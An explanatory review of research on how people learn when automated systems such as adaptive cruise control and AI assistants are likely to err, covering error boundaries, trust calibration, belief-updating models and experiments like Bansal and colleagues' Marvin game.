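# How people learn when automated systems fail, and what reported confidence leaves out

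## What is a mental model of failure?

People who use an automated system that sometimes fails need some idea of when it will fail. In psychology and computer science, a mental model is the picture of a system that a person uses to anticipate what the system will do. A mental model of failure is the part of that picture that covers the conditions under which the person believes the system is right or wrong.

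Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead. A driver using it who is approaching a bend with fog beyond it has to judge beforehand whether the system will work there. Kia's *Limitations of Smart Cruise Control*, a page from an owner's manual, lists more than forty circumstances in which the system may not work properly, including curves and thick fog. On a curve, the car may fail to detect a vehicle in its own lane and speed up. In its 2025 Leaf manual, Nissan tells owners not to use the equivalent function on roads with sharp curves, in heavy rain or in fog.

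Fog and bends are situational cues, which are features of the case or its surroundings that a person can perceive and that predict failure. Other conditions on Kia's list also predict failure but are less useful to the driver, who can hardly perceive them. For example, the system may fail because the front radar is too hot or too cold, or because the vehicle ahead is made of material that does not reflect radar.

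### How a system works and when it errs

Knowing how a system works is different from knowing when it errs. Volvo's *Adaptive cruise control conditions and limitations* contains a little information about both. It explains that the car combines radar and camera to follow the vehicle ahead, and it warns vaguely about failure, stating that the detection system cannot handle all traffic, weather or road conditions.

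Knowing how a system works can help a person work out where it will fail. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on why people rely on machines too much or too little, Lee and See (2004) distinguish information about performance (what the automation does, and how reliably) from information about process (how it operates). They note that people draw inferences from one to the other. A driver who knows about the camera can guess that low sun will be a problem without having read it anywhere. But the driver can't work out how thick the fog must be before the system loses the car ahead just from knowing that it uses radar and a camera. Someone who has never heard of radar can also learn from a few bad moments that the system performs poorly on tight bends.

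People are unlikely to remember all forty entries. In his 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman distinguishes the conceptual model of a device, which engineers and teachers design to be accurate and complete, from the mental model a user has. He watched experienced users of pocket calculators think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems. They all cleared the machine before each new problem, usually by pressing the button several times, although only the simplest type of calculator needed clearing. Many knew the extra presses were unnecessary. Norman thought the habit was sensible because one crude rule worked on every machine, so users didn't have to remember which ones needed clearing.

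He concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people mix up similar devices. The models need not be technically accurate, but they have to work. A driver who switches off cruise control in any rain has such a model. It is cruder than the truth and leaves some of the system's abilities unused, but it is easy to remember and carries over to the next rental car.

### The error boundary and what a person can see

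Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give the idea a formal version. They consider a system that makes a recommendation which a person then accepts or overrides. Write *x* for the input and *h*(*x*) for the system's output. The error boundary is a function

*f* : (*x*, *h*(*x*)) → {T, F}

which gives T where the output is right and F where it is wrong. (A classifier also has a decision boundary, which separates the inputs that get one recommendation from those that get another. That is a different thing.) The person's mental model, in its simplest form, is

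*m* : *x*′ → {T, F}

where T means that the person expects the system to be right, and *x*′ stands for the features that the person has access to. If *m* gives T where *f* gives F, the person accepts a wrong output. If *m* gives F where *f* gives T, the person throws away a right one.

The features in *x*′ limit how accurate *m* can be. Suppose that a driver meets 100 stretches of clear, straight road that all look alike, and that the system fails on five of them because the radar is too cold. Since *x*′ is the same for all 100, *m* must give the same answer for all 100. That answer is wrong five times if it is T and 95 times if it is F. More practice will not help, because *x*′ leaves out the radar's temperature, the one feature that sets the five apart. Bansal and colleagues call this a representation mismatch, and it makes failures with a definite cause look random to the driver.

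Whether the driver should accept the output when failures look random depends on the stakes. Let *q* be the share of failures among cases that look the same, *g* the gain from accepting a right output and *l* the loss from accepting a wrong one, and suppose that doing the task oneself brings neither gain nor loss. Accepting is then better on average than doing the task oneself only if (1 − *q*)*g* > *ql*, which means that *q* must be below *g*/(*g* + *l*). In the game that Bansal and colleagues built for their experiments, players gained 4 cents for accepting a right output and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, so the threshold was one failure in five cases. On a motorway the loss is so large that one failure in twenty would be far too many.

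A yes-or-no model is therefore too coarse for many purposes. Bansal and colleagues allow for a richer model that gives a probability and also uses the system's output and confidence as inputs. One reason to display confidence is that the system may have information about something the person cannot perceive.

The mismatch can also favour the person. A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking the prescribed medication when the change isn't in the electronic record that the system uses. The doctor can then distinguish between two patients whose records are identical, and override the recommendation for one while accepting it for the other.

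### Trust, reliance and confidence

Several related terms are easy to run together. The examples below mostly stay with the driver.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The attitude that a system will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose | A driver feels sure that the car will brake in time |
| Reliance | Acting on the system's output, or leaving a task to it | The driver leaves the braking to the car |
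| Overreliance | Accepting the output when it is wrong | The driver does not brake, and the system has missed a stopped van |
| Underreliance | Rejecting the output when it is right | The driver switches the system off on a road it would have handled |
| Displayed confidence | The system's own estimate, shown as a number, a gauge or words, that its present output is correct | A dashboard gauge drops to 70% as the fog thickens |
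| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases that are correct at that confidence | Of 100 occasions on which the gauge shows 70%, the system copes on 70 |
| Outcome feedback | Information, after the event, on whether the system was right | The driver sees the car slow down smoothly behind a lorry |
| Team performance | The result that person and system achieve together, including the costs of errors and checking | A trip's safety and comfort, less the effort of supervising the car |

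The definition of trust comes from Lee and See, who treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust makes people more likely to rely on automation but doesn't determine whether they do. An operator may trust the automation but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. So a driver who takes over before a bend may distrust the system, or may just enjoy driving.

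Lee and See use "calibration" in a second sense, to mean the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Calibration in the first sense doesn't guarantee it in the second, because a driver may ignore a perfectly calibrated gauge. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, complain that some researchers still try to maximize trust, when they should aim for trust that fits the system's reliability in the situation at hand.

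Outcome feedback is also less common than the driving example suggests. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Some of those users may have noticed the failure without saying so, so the share who missed it could be lower than 79%. But it is unlikely that all of them noticed, and people cannot correct their mental models using errors they never learn about.

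### Why one accuracy figure does not say what to check

Developers often summarise a system's reliability in one number. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor using a system that predicts whether patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is 98% accurate, but that figure leaves out the fact that it errs on elderly patients.

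As an invented example, suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 patients, all of them among the 200 who are elderly. The system is then right for 90% of the elderly patients and all of the others. A doctor who knows this can check the 200 elderly patients and, if the checks are good, catch all 20 errors. A doctor who knows only that the system is 98% accurate overall has no reason to check one patient rather than another. If this doctor checks 200 patients at random, equally good checks will catch four errors on average.

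A confidence display helps people choose which patients to check only if confidence differs between cases that go well and cases that go badly. If it showed 98% for every one of the 1,000 patients, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for that choice. Lee and See argue that trust should similarly have what they call specificity, meaning that it should vary with the function in use and the current circumstances, and not just follow the system's average performance.

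A system's overall accuracy helps a person decide whether the system is worth having and roughly how much checking to plan for. But Bansal and colleagues found in experiments that people can be much more likely to spot one system's errors than another's, even when the two systems are equally accurate.

### Three ways of measuring a mental model

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly. They infer it from what people say about the system, what people predict it will do, or how people use its output, and each method can miss something.

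**Questionnaires** are cheap, and they can cover situations that would be dangerous to stage. But people can know things they do not act on, as Norman's calculator users did. The questions may also test the wrong kind of mental model. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant. Half had watched a four-minute video on how to use it, and half a nine-minute video that also explained how it produces its suggestions. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. People who had watched the longer video did better on questions about how the assistant works internally, but submitted letters with more errors per word (a moderate effect, *d* = 0.67).

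These results are not enough to conclude that explanations make people careless. The groups were small, the short-video group had more native English speakers (67% against 42%), and the difference in accepted errors went the other way in an eight-person pilot. The study does show that scoring well on questions about how the assistant works does not guarantee that someone will catch its errors. None of the test's seven questions were about where the assistant goes wrong. Including one might not have helped much, since all the participants said in interviews that they had noticed the mistakes.

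Asking people to **predict** whether the system will get a given case right comes closer to measuring whether they know its error boundary. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Kelly and colleagues asked people to predict an AI agent's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions and paid them according to how close they came. But a person can correctly predict nine right answers out of 12 without knowing which three will be wrong, and testing for that knowledge requires asking about each question separately. Han and colleagues raise another objection, which applies to translation in particular. A translation can contain many small flaws and still serve its purpose, or read well and get the one important fact wrong, so someone who predicts quality scores accurately may not know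 which errors matter.

Instead, they observed **reliance**. They gave 16 recorded French passages, with machine translations into English, to 45 people with varying knowledge of French. For each sentence, participants could accept the machine translation or ask for a professional one. A separate program then answered a question using the finished text, so that participants could not rely on general knowledge. A right answer earned up to 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence sent to the professional, and a wrong answer lost six. To score well, participants had to identify the sentence with the damaging error and accept the machine translation for the rest.

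The great advantage of choices like these is that they have real consequences for the person making them, but they reflect people's fears as well as their beliefs. Participants with only basic French drifted further from the best possible score as the task went on, which Han and colleagues attribute to these participants requesting more professional translations to avoid the penalty. An observer cannot tell from the request alone whether someone suspected an error in that sentence or was being cautious. Someone who checks everything will never accept an error, even without a mental model of failure. Collecting predictions as well as observing choices would help to separate belief from caution.

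All three methods also depend on which cases the researchers include. Walker and colleagues point out that a driver's trust can match a system's abilities well in some situations and badly in others, especially new ones. They also note that a driver who has met only a few kinds of situation is still inexperienced, however far they have driven. Researchers who test drivers on a straight, dry motorway will learn little about what those drivers expect on a foggy bend.

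## How do people learn from experience how reliable a system is?

People who find out how a system's outputs turned out can use that outcome feedback to estimate how often the system is right. Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with the delta rule. Under this rule, a person compares each outcome with their current estimate and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

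The outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error that the person adds to the estimate.

Suppose a driver believes that adaptive cruise control works 90% of the time, and has a learning rate of 0.2. After one failure, the estimate falls to 0.90 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.90) = 0.72. A success would have raised it only to 0.92. The failure changes the estimate nine times as much because it was much more surprising. It then takes five successes in a row to bring the estimate back above 0.90.

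The estimate is in effect a weighted average of past outcomes that gives recent ones the most weight. At a learning rate of 0.2, the latest outcome has 20% of the weight, the one before it 16%, and the last ten together 89%. This helps the driver adapt if the system gets worse, say after a faulty software update. But the estimate never settles. If the system works 90% of the time and fails at random, the driver's estimate will keep fluctuating around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

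### One estimate or several

The delta rule does not specify which conditions an estimate covers. For example, two drivers might both start with an estimate of 0.90 and a learning rate of 0.2, and each have their cruise control fail once in fog. If one driver keeps a single estimate for all weather, it falls to 0.72. The other driver keeps separate estimates for fog and clear weather, so only the fog estimate falls.

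Both drivers then have five successful drives in clear weather. The single estimate returns to 0.91, so the driver who relies on it enters the next bank of fog expecting the system to work. The driver with separate estimates still puts the chance of success in fog at 0.72.

More driving won't correct the single estimate. If the system works 98% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog, and one drive in ten is foggy, the estimate will stay around 94%, which is slightly too low for clear weather and far too high for fog.

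Keeping separate estimates leaves a driver with fewer outcomes to learn each one from. The driver sees one outcome in fog for every nine in clear weather, and must already suspect that fog affects the car's reliability to track it separately. A driver could also keep a separate estimate for each level of displayed confidence, and so learn how often the car is right when it displays "70%".

### Which learning rule fits people best?

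Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments in which students classified vessels on a maritime display into six types, such as cargo vessels. After each choice, students saw an automated recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then saw the right answer. They then used a slider to estimate the probability that the automation's next classification would be correct.

In seven of the eight conditions, the automation's reliability changed during the task, and nobody told the students when. In one condition it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels. In another it dropped from 90% to 30% for 40 vessels and then recovered. On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability, but they lagged behind it and didn't fully reach it.

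Strickland and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the answers of 240 of these students to see which learning rule best reproduced each person's series of estimates. They compared the delta rule with several others.

One was Bayesian averaging, in which the person assumes that the system has a single fixed reliability and gives every outcome equal weight. If someone's starting belief is equivalent to having seen nine right answers and one wrong, a failure lowers their estimate of reliability from 0.90 to 0.82. If they have seen 90 right answers in 100, a failure lowers it only to 0.89. Bayesian averaging is therefore a delta rule whose learning rate shrinks as experience accumulates.

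In the two-kernel delta rule, a person keeps two running estimates of the system's reliability, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but reports the fast one when the two differ by more than some threshold. In an invented example, both estimates start at 0.90, the learning rates are 0.05 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.3. After one failure the estimates are 0.86 and 0.54, so the person reports 0.54. If the system then succeeds, the gap falls below the threshold and the person reports 0.86 again. If it fails a second time, the person reports 0.32. The reported estimate therefore drops sharply but briefly after a single failure, and stays low for longer after a run of failures.

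In memory sampling, the person recalls past experience when asked, rather than keeping a running estimate. In one version, the person recalls a single occasion, most likely a recent one, and judges by that. In stepwise revision, the person keeps an estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough, then forms a new one from the outcomes since the last apparent change.

Strickland and colleagues scored each model on how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The two-kernel delta rule came first in seven of the eight conditions. It came second in the eighth, but would have come first there too if one student with unusual answers had been excluded.

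The results for individual students were much more mixed. For 83% of the students, one model was clearly better than the rest. The table gives the share of those students whom each model described best, which varied a lot between conditions.

| Model | How the person forms the estimate | Share of students, lowest to highest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, with one or two running estimates | Corrects the last estimate by part of the prediction error | 26–61% |
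| Memory sampling that favours recent events | Recalls one past occasion, or sometimes an overall average | 0–43% |
| Stepwise revision | Keeps the estimate until it seems clearly wrong | 9–37% |
| No learning | Gives roughly the same answer throughout | 7–47% |
| Bayesian averaging | Weights all past outcomes equally | 0–9% |
| Matching recent sequences | Recalls what followed the same run of successes and failures before | 0–4% |

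The two-kernel rule is the best single description of the group, but the group's members seem to learn in different ways, and some may not have been trying to learn. It would therefore be wrong to say that people in general learn by this rule.

Bayesian averaging did badly because of a recency effect: the automation's latest result had a large influence on the students' next estimate. Giving weight to recent results makes sense when reliability may shift without warning, as it did here, but the students gave them too much weight in the short run. Hutchinson and colleagues had fixed the number of correct recommendations in each block of eight or ten vessels, so a failure made the next recommendation slightly more likely to be right, yet the students lowered their estimates after a failure.

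All of these models track overall reliability. Their only input is the series of right and wrong outcomes, so they ignore fog and every other feature of the case. That suits the maritime task, in which the automation's errors were unrelated to the vessels' features, so the students had no error boundary to discover. The models could explain how a driver learns that cruise control has got worse, but not how the driver learns that it fails in fog. Strickland and colleagues suggest that similar rules might describe how people learn about conditions in which a system errs only some of the time, but they did not test this.

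### Why failures count for more than successes

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured people's trust in an automated aid after every use. The 75 participants saw a series of pictures and then, in 40 trials, had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they chose a picture, received a recommendation from the aid, chose again and learned whether their final answer was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

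Trust rose between 1.2 and 1.9 points on average after a correct recommendation and fell between 3.7 and 5.0 points after a wrong one. Yang and colleagues made two comparisons in which the participant's choices were the same and only the aid's recommendation differed. In one, trust fell 2.6 times as far as it rose, and in the other, 3.1 times as far.

The delta rule predicts much of this apparent bias against machines that fail. At the end of the experiment, trust was roughly 71 points across the three groups. If we treat that as a reliability estimate of 0.71, a person following the delta rule would lower it about 2.4 times as far after a failure as they would raise it after a success. The comparison is rough, because trust is an attitude and not an estimate of reliability. Still, it suggests that people can lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success without being especially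 unforgiving.

The delta rule cannot explain another finding, that participants lost less trust in the aid when its mistake did no harm. Sometimes a participant first chose the right picture and the aid then recommended the wrong one. Trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant followed the aid and got the answer wrong, but by 3.7 points if the participant ignored the aid and got it right. The aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases.

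The difference is small (*d* = 0.36), and the task was simple. But if the difference carries over to driving, a driver who brakes in time after the car misses a stopped van may learn less from the incident than they should. People who are good at catching errors would then be slower to correct their view of the system.

### When distrust spreads

Modern cars contain several automated functions, and a driver may use one estimate of reliability for all of them. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) distinguishes two ways a driver might respond when adaptive cruise control fails. Drivers with component-specific trust lose trust only in cruise control, while those with system-wide trust also lose trust in functions that have worked perfectly, such as lane keeping.

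The distinction goes back to work with simulated drones. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people watch two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone mission. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), they reported that people tended to treat a perfectly reliable aid and an unreliable one as a single unit.

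That mistake is wasteful, because the perfect aid needs no checking. But it is hard to generalise from two aids, and the participants were busy with the tracking task. Someone with little attention to spare may be unable to track each aid's reliability separately, or may sensibly decide that it isn't worth the effort.

A multipurpose AI assistant makes the same problem more acute, because one interface covers tasks the system does well and tasks it does badly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on three tasks, in varying order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the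 correct answer and the AI's answer, and said how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Participants who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief about 3 points higher. (A simpler analysis, which did not account for some people being more optimistic throughout, gave 4 points.) They were therefore closer to starting afresh for each task, which would carry over none of the 10 points, than to keeping one estimate for the whole assistant, which would carry over all of them. They also adjusted for the kind of task, starting with higher beliefs for travel and pictures than for grammar.

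Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. Someone who knows nothing about how an assistant performs on a new task might reasonably take its success on another task as weak evidence that the system is well made. The carry-over did harm in this study because the researchers had scripted accuracy to differ widely between tasks, as it may in real assistants too.

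Participants' starting beliefs also varied with their general tendency to trust automation, which they rated from 1 to 5 in a questionnaire before the tasks began. Each extra point on the questionnaire went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. Someone's first estimate of a system may therefore reflect their attitude to machines in general as much as anything they have seen that system do.

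### Blaming the wrong decision

The delta rule requires an outcome that the person can match to a particular output. With many chatbot answers, the user never learns the outcome. In other settings, the outcome comes only after a series of decisions, and the person has to work out which of them caused it.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Players used five aircraft to defend their own carrier and attack the enemy's. They made one decision a minute for up to seven minutes. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defense, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players could follow the damage as it happened, but the final score appeared at the end of each game. The analysis covers 26 people, who each played six games.

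Neither adviser was ideal. The defence adviser favoured sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but scores were highest when aircraft were sent later and a few at a time. The attack adviser favoured attacking early, but attack timing affected the score less. Players who lost therefore had more to gain from rethinking their defence than their attack.

After bad games, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they left their defence unchanged. After good games, they mostly kept their timing. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players misjudged which decisions had caused the loss and corrected the less important one. Someone who learns this way could come to distrust the attack adviser for losses caused largely by following the defence adviser.

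The evidence for misplaced blame is suggestive at best. Players may have delayed the attack to keep aircraft in reserve for defence, which is a sensible response to losing a carrier. Players whose defence matched the adviser's pattern also changed their defence fairly often after bad games, so they weren't ignoring it. Parakh and Feigh did not analyse players' answers about when they thought each adviser had been wrong, which would have shown more directly whom the players blamed. They also identified the best strategy from players' scores, without proving that it was optimal.

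Still, this difficulty arises whenever people learn only the combined result of several decisions. If a team makes seven decisions and learns only that it lost, the loss could have many explanations. Applying the delta rule to all seven decisions would lower the team's estimate of the good advice as well as the bad.

### When feedback changes nothing

People can also change their stated beliefs too little after clear and immediate feedback. In their experiment with the three tasks, Biswas and colleagues asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what if it were wrong. They used the replies to work out how firmly each person held their starting belief, and so how far a Bayesian learner with the same starting belief would move after each outcome. On average, participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the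 Bayesian learner would.

That average is misleading. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same 7,200 trials and found that the participant's stated belief did not change at all in 67.3% of them. The reports that did change moved by about 95% of what the Bayesian benchmark required, so the typical participant was not making a half-sized correction every time.

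The 95% figure needs some caution, as the same researchers acknowledge, because selecting only the reports that moved is bound to make the response to feedback look stronger. The figure does not show that people are good Bayesians whenever they pay attention.

Participants were more likely to change their reported belief when an outcome surprised them more. The odds of a change were almost four times as high when the belief and the outcome were at opposite ends of the scale as when they matched. Participants who changed their reports closed about 19% of the gap, close to the learning rate of 0.2 in the driver's example. A combination of stepwise revision and the delta rule might therefore describe these participants fairly well. Under this combination, small surprises leave the report unchanged and large ones lead to a partial correction.

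People's beliefs may change even when their reported estimates don't. A participant may have shifted from 80% to 78% and not bothered to report it, or may think only in round numbers. The slider's design can also affect what people report. Hutchinson and colleagues reset theirs to 50% before every judgment, so students had to enter their estimate again each time. If a slider stays where the person last left it, leaving it there takes less effort than moving it, so revision may look more stepwise than it is.

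Rounding and laziness are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Some participants never changed their stated belief within any of the three tasks, and their beliefs stayed about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy. The other participants started about equally far off but reduced the gap to 21 points. Both groups received equally surprising feedback.

### From belief to reliance

A change in belief matters in practice only if it changes what people do. In the experiment with the three tasks, the estimates imply that participants' odds of letting the AI answer were about 21% higher when they rated its accuracy 10 points higher, and about 14% lower when their confidence in themselves was 10 points higher. The relationship is clear but loose, so a modest change in belief will often not change the decision.

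In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas and colleagues list several ways feedback can fail. It may leave the belief unchanged, change it too little, or change it without changing reliance. They did not measure how often the last of these happens. They report only that stated beliefs changed about as often after participants had let the AI answer (30% of trials) as after they had answered themselves (33%). Because this compares trials by who answered before the feedback, it does not show whether participants relied on the AI less after their belief had fallen.

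Continuing to rely on a system after lowering one's estimate of its reliability isn't necessarily a mistake. The best choice changes only when the estimate crosses a threshold that depends on the stakes, which was 0.80 in Bansal and colleagues' game. A player whose estimate dropped from 0.95 to 0.85 should have kept relying on the system, while one whose estimate dropped from 0.82 to 0.78 should have stopped. To tell whether someone is relying on a system too much, researchers need to know that person's estimate for the case at hand and what they stand to gain or lose.

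## What makes the conditions of failure easy or hard to learn?

Learning that a system is wrong one time in five is easier than learning which cases it will get wrong. To study how people learn the conditions of failure, researchers need a system whose error boundary they know and can change. For the experiments in *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues used an online game they had developed in their research on updates to AI systems. The players were crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

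In the game, objects arrive one at a time on an assembly line, and the player decides whether each one is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always produces the right answer. The game then shows the result and updates the player's score. Players can see features such as an object's shape, colour and size, but not its contents. Marvin has access to all the features but still makes mistakes.

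The game assigns defects at random, so players can't get better at spotting them and can only learn to recognize when Marvin is wrong.

### Why knowing the accuracy earns nothing

Accepting a right recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16, and computing the answer earns nothing. If *p* is the probability that Marvin is right about an object, accepting its advice earns on average

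4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents.

This is positive only if *p* is above the threshold of 0.8 mentioned earlier. Below that, the player should press the button.

In a related experiment with the same game, Bansal and colleagues initially set Marvin's overall accuracy at 80%. At that accuracy, a player who either accepts everything or computes everything earns nothing on average. A player who knows the error boundary accepts the 80 right answers in every 100, computes the other 20 and earns $3.20.

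### Three properties that affect learning

Bansal and colleagues describe Marvin's errors with logical formulas. If Marvin is wrong about small circles and nothing else, the formula is

size = small ∧ shape = circle

where ∧ means "and". Each of the two conditions is called a literal, and literals joined by "and" form a conjunction. A longer formula can join several conjunctions with ∨, which means "or". In the paper's medical example, a system is wrong about older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure:

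(age = old ∧ blood pressure = high) ∨ (age = young ∧ blood pressure = low)

Parsimony is the simplicity of the error boundary. The medical boundary has two conjunctions with two literals each, so it is less parsimonious than the boundary for small circles, which has one conjunction.

Stochasticity is the extent to which the formula fails to separate errors from right answers. If a system is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else, its error boundary is non-stochastic. If it is right about 10% of those patients, the boundary is slightly stochastic. Two probabilities describe stochasticity: P(error | match), the chance of an error when a case matches the formula, and P(error | no match), the chance when it does not. For a non-stochastic boundary, they are 1 and 0.

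Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why real boundaries are stochastic. Developers may accept some errors near the decision boundary to get a simpler model that generalises better. The person may be unable to see a feature the system uses, as with the radar's temperature. The outcome may also be partly unpredictable, so that two patients with identical records fare differently.

Task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. If every feature has two possible values and the boundary is a conjunction of two literals, there are 12 possible boundaries with three features and 180 with ten. Each additional feature gives the player more possible explanations for the same mistake.

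### The player who blamed red circles

On average, workers got better at the game. Bansal and colleagues compared what workers earned in each round with what a player who knew the error boundary would have earned. The gap shrank as the game went on, and was widest early on and in rounds when Marvin was wrong.

One worker played a version of the game with three visible features, in which Marvin was wrong about every small circle. Early on, the worker accepted wrong advice about a small red circle and lost 16 cents. The worker then began to compute the answer for small red circles, but kept accepting Marvin's advice about small blue ones and lost money on at least three of them.

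The worker eventually learned to compute for small blue circles too. They then accepted wrong advice about a small red circle, the kind of object they had learned to avoid at the start. They began treating all small circles alike only after that mistake, and they played perfectly from then on.

Bansal and colleagues call a mental model like the worker's first one overfitted, because it leaves out some of the cases where the system fails. An over-generalised model includes cases where the system succeeds, such as that of a player who distrusts Marvin on all small shapes, including squares. A model can also have both faults. A player who distrusted Marvin on small red objects of any shape would needlessly compute for small red squares and still lose money on small blue circles.

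Some of these mistakes reduce a player's earnings more than others. Suppose that size, colour and shape each have two values and that all eight kinds of object are equally common. The table shows what players with different mental models would earn over 80 objects if Marvin is wrong about small circles.

| Player distrusts Marvin on | Kind of mental model | Earnings over 80 objects |
|---|---|---|
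| Small circles | Correct | $2.40 |
| All small shapes | Over-generalised | $1.60 |
| Small red circles | Overfitted | $0.80 |
| Small red shapes | Both faults | $0.40 |
| Nothing | No model of failure | −$0.80 |

When errors are this costly, it is better to distrust too many cases than too few. But an over-generalised model may also be harder to correct. A player with an overfitted model soon loses 16 cents by accepting Marvin's advice on a small blue circle. A player who computes the answer for every small shape earns nothing on a small square whether or not Marvin was right, so the score doesn't show that the model is too broad. To find out, the player would have to compare the computed answer with Marvin's advice or risk accepting the advice.

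The worker had enough information to find the rule sooner. If the rule has exactly two literals, a mistake on a small red circle leaves three possibilities: small circles, small red shapes and red circles. A mistake on a small blue circle then rules out the two involving red. But the worker didn't know how long the rule was and had to remember earlier mistakes while playing. The account is the researchers' interpretation of one person's choices. It illustrates one way learning can go wrong, but not how often that happens.

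### Which boundaries people learned best

Bansal and colleagues compared scores across many versions of the game. Some features may be more noticeable than others, so they gave different players equivalent rules that used different features. For example, Marvin might be wrong about red squares for one player and about blue circles for another.

Players earned more when the error boundary had one conjunction of two literals than when it had two such conjunctions. In the simpler version, Marvin might err on red squares, and in the harder one, on red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose, so giving people more information about each case can make it harder for them to learn which cases the system gets wrong.

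When the boundary was a single conjunction and the number of features stayed the same, players earned more if the conjunction contained more literals, which is the opposite of what parsimony would suggest. Bansal and colleagues explain that more literals make the errors more specific. With three visible features and three literals, all the objects that Marvin gets wrong look identical, say small blue circles, so the player only has to remember one kind of object. With one literal, such as "blue", Marvin gets four kinds of object wrong, and the player has to notice what they have in common.

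This explanation is plausible, but if longer conjunctions also made Marvin wrong less often, that alone could have raised scores. Bansal and colleagues also report the opposite result from their research on system updates, in which workers found boundaries with fewer literals easier to learn. The claim that one conjunction is easier to learn than two therefore has stronger support than any general claim that shorter formulas are easier.

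### When errors fall on both sides

Bansal and colleagues studied stochasticity by varying the two error probabilities. The last two columns of the table show the result of the payoff formula for each condition.

| Condition | P(error \| no match) | P(error \| match) | Average earnings from accepting, no match | Average earnings from accepting, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 1 | 4 cents | −16 cents |
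| Some noise on one side | 0 | 0.85 | 4 cents | −13 cents |
| More noise on one side | 0 | 0.70 | 4 cents | −10 cents |
| Noise on both sides | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1 cent | −13 cents |

In all four conditions, a player who knows the formula should compute if the object matches it and accept if it doesn't. In the first three conditions, the share of workers who chose the best action rose to 100% during the game. In the fourth, which had noise on both sides, it stayed close to 50%.

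Part of the reason is that players learn less from a mistake when Marvin can also be wrong about objects that don't match the formula. In the first three conditions, he is wrong only about objects that match it, so every mistake identifies a matching object. Suppose a player knows that the rule has two literals, considers all 12 possible rules equally likely and then sees Marvin fail on a small red circle and a small blue one. If Marvin errs only on matching objects, the rule must be "small circles". With the probabilities in the last row, the chance of that rule is only 52%, because either mistake might have been on an object that doesn't match.

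The payoffs provide another explanation. If a quarter of objects match the formula, a player who knows it earns $3.00 per 100 objects in each of the first three conditions, but only 75 cents with noise on both sides. In that last condition, even this player would lose 16 cents each on 15% of the recommendations they accepted. Workers may have had some idea of the formula but decided accepting Marvin's advice wasn't worth the risk. The experiment recorded only choices, so it can't distinguish these workers from those who had learned nothing.

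A similar doubt applies to the condition with more noise on one side. Marvin was right in more rounds, yet fewer than half of the workers accepted its advice in those rounds. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that noise made it harder to trust Marvin and to learn the boundary. But some of the apparent mistrust may have been sound strategy, because a worker who knew the formula perfectly would have rejected Marvin's advice about every matching object, including the 30% that Marvin got right.

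The experiment is good evidence that stray errors outside the expected conditions make those conditions much harder to learn. It is weaker evidence that people can't learn such conditions at all, because participants had little to gain from learning them.

### How far the results reach

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition and removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying. That left about 19 per condition. But workers who tried and failed to learn the boundary would also score low in this game, so the exclusion probably makes learning look easier than it was. The 100% in the one-sided conditions describes only the workers who remained. The exclusion affects comparisons between conditions less, because the researchers removed the same share from each.

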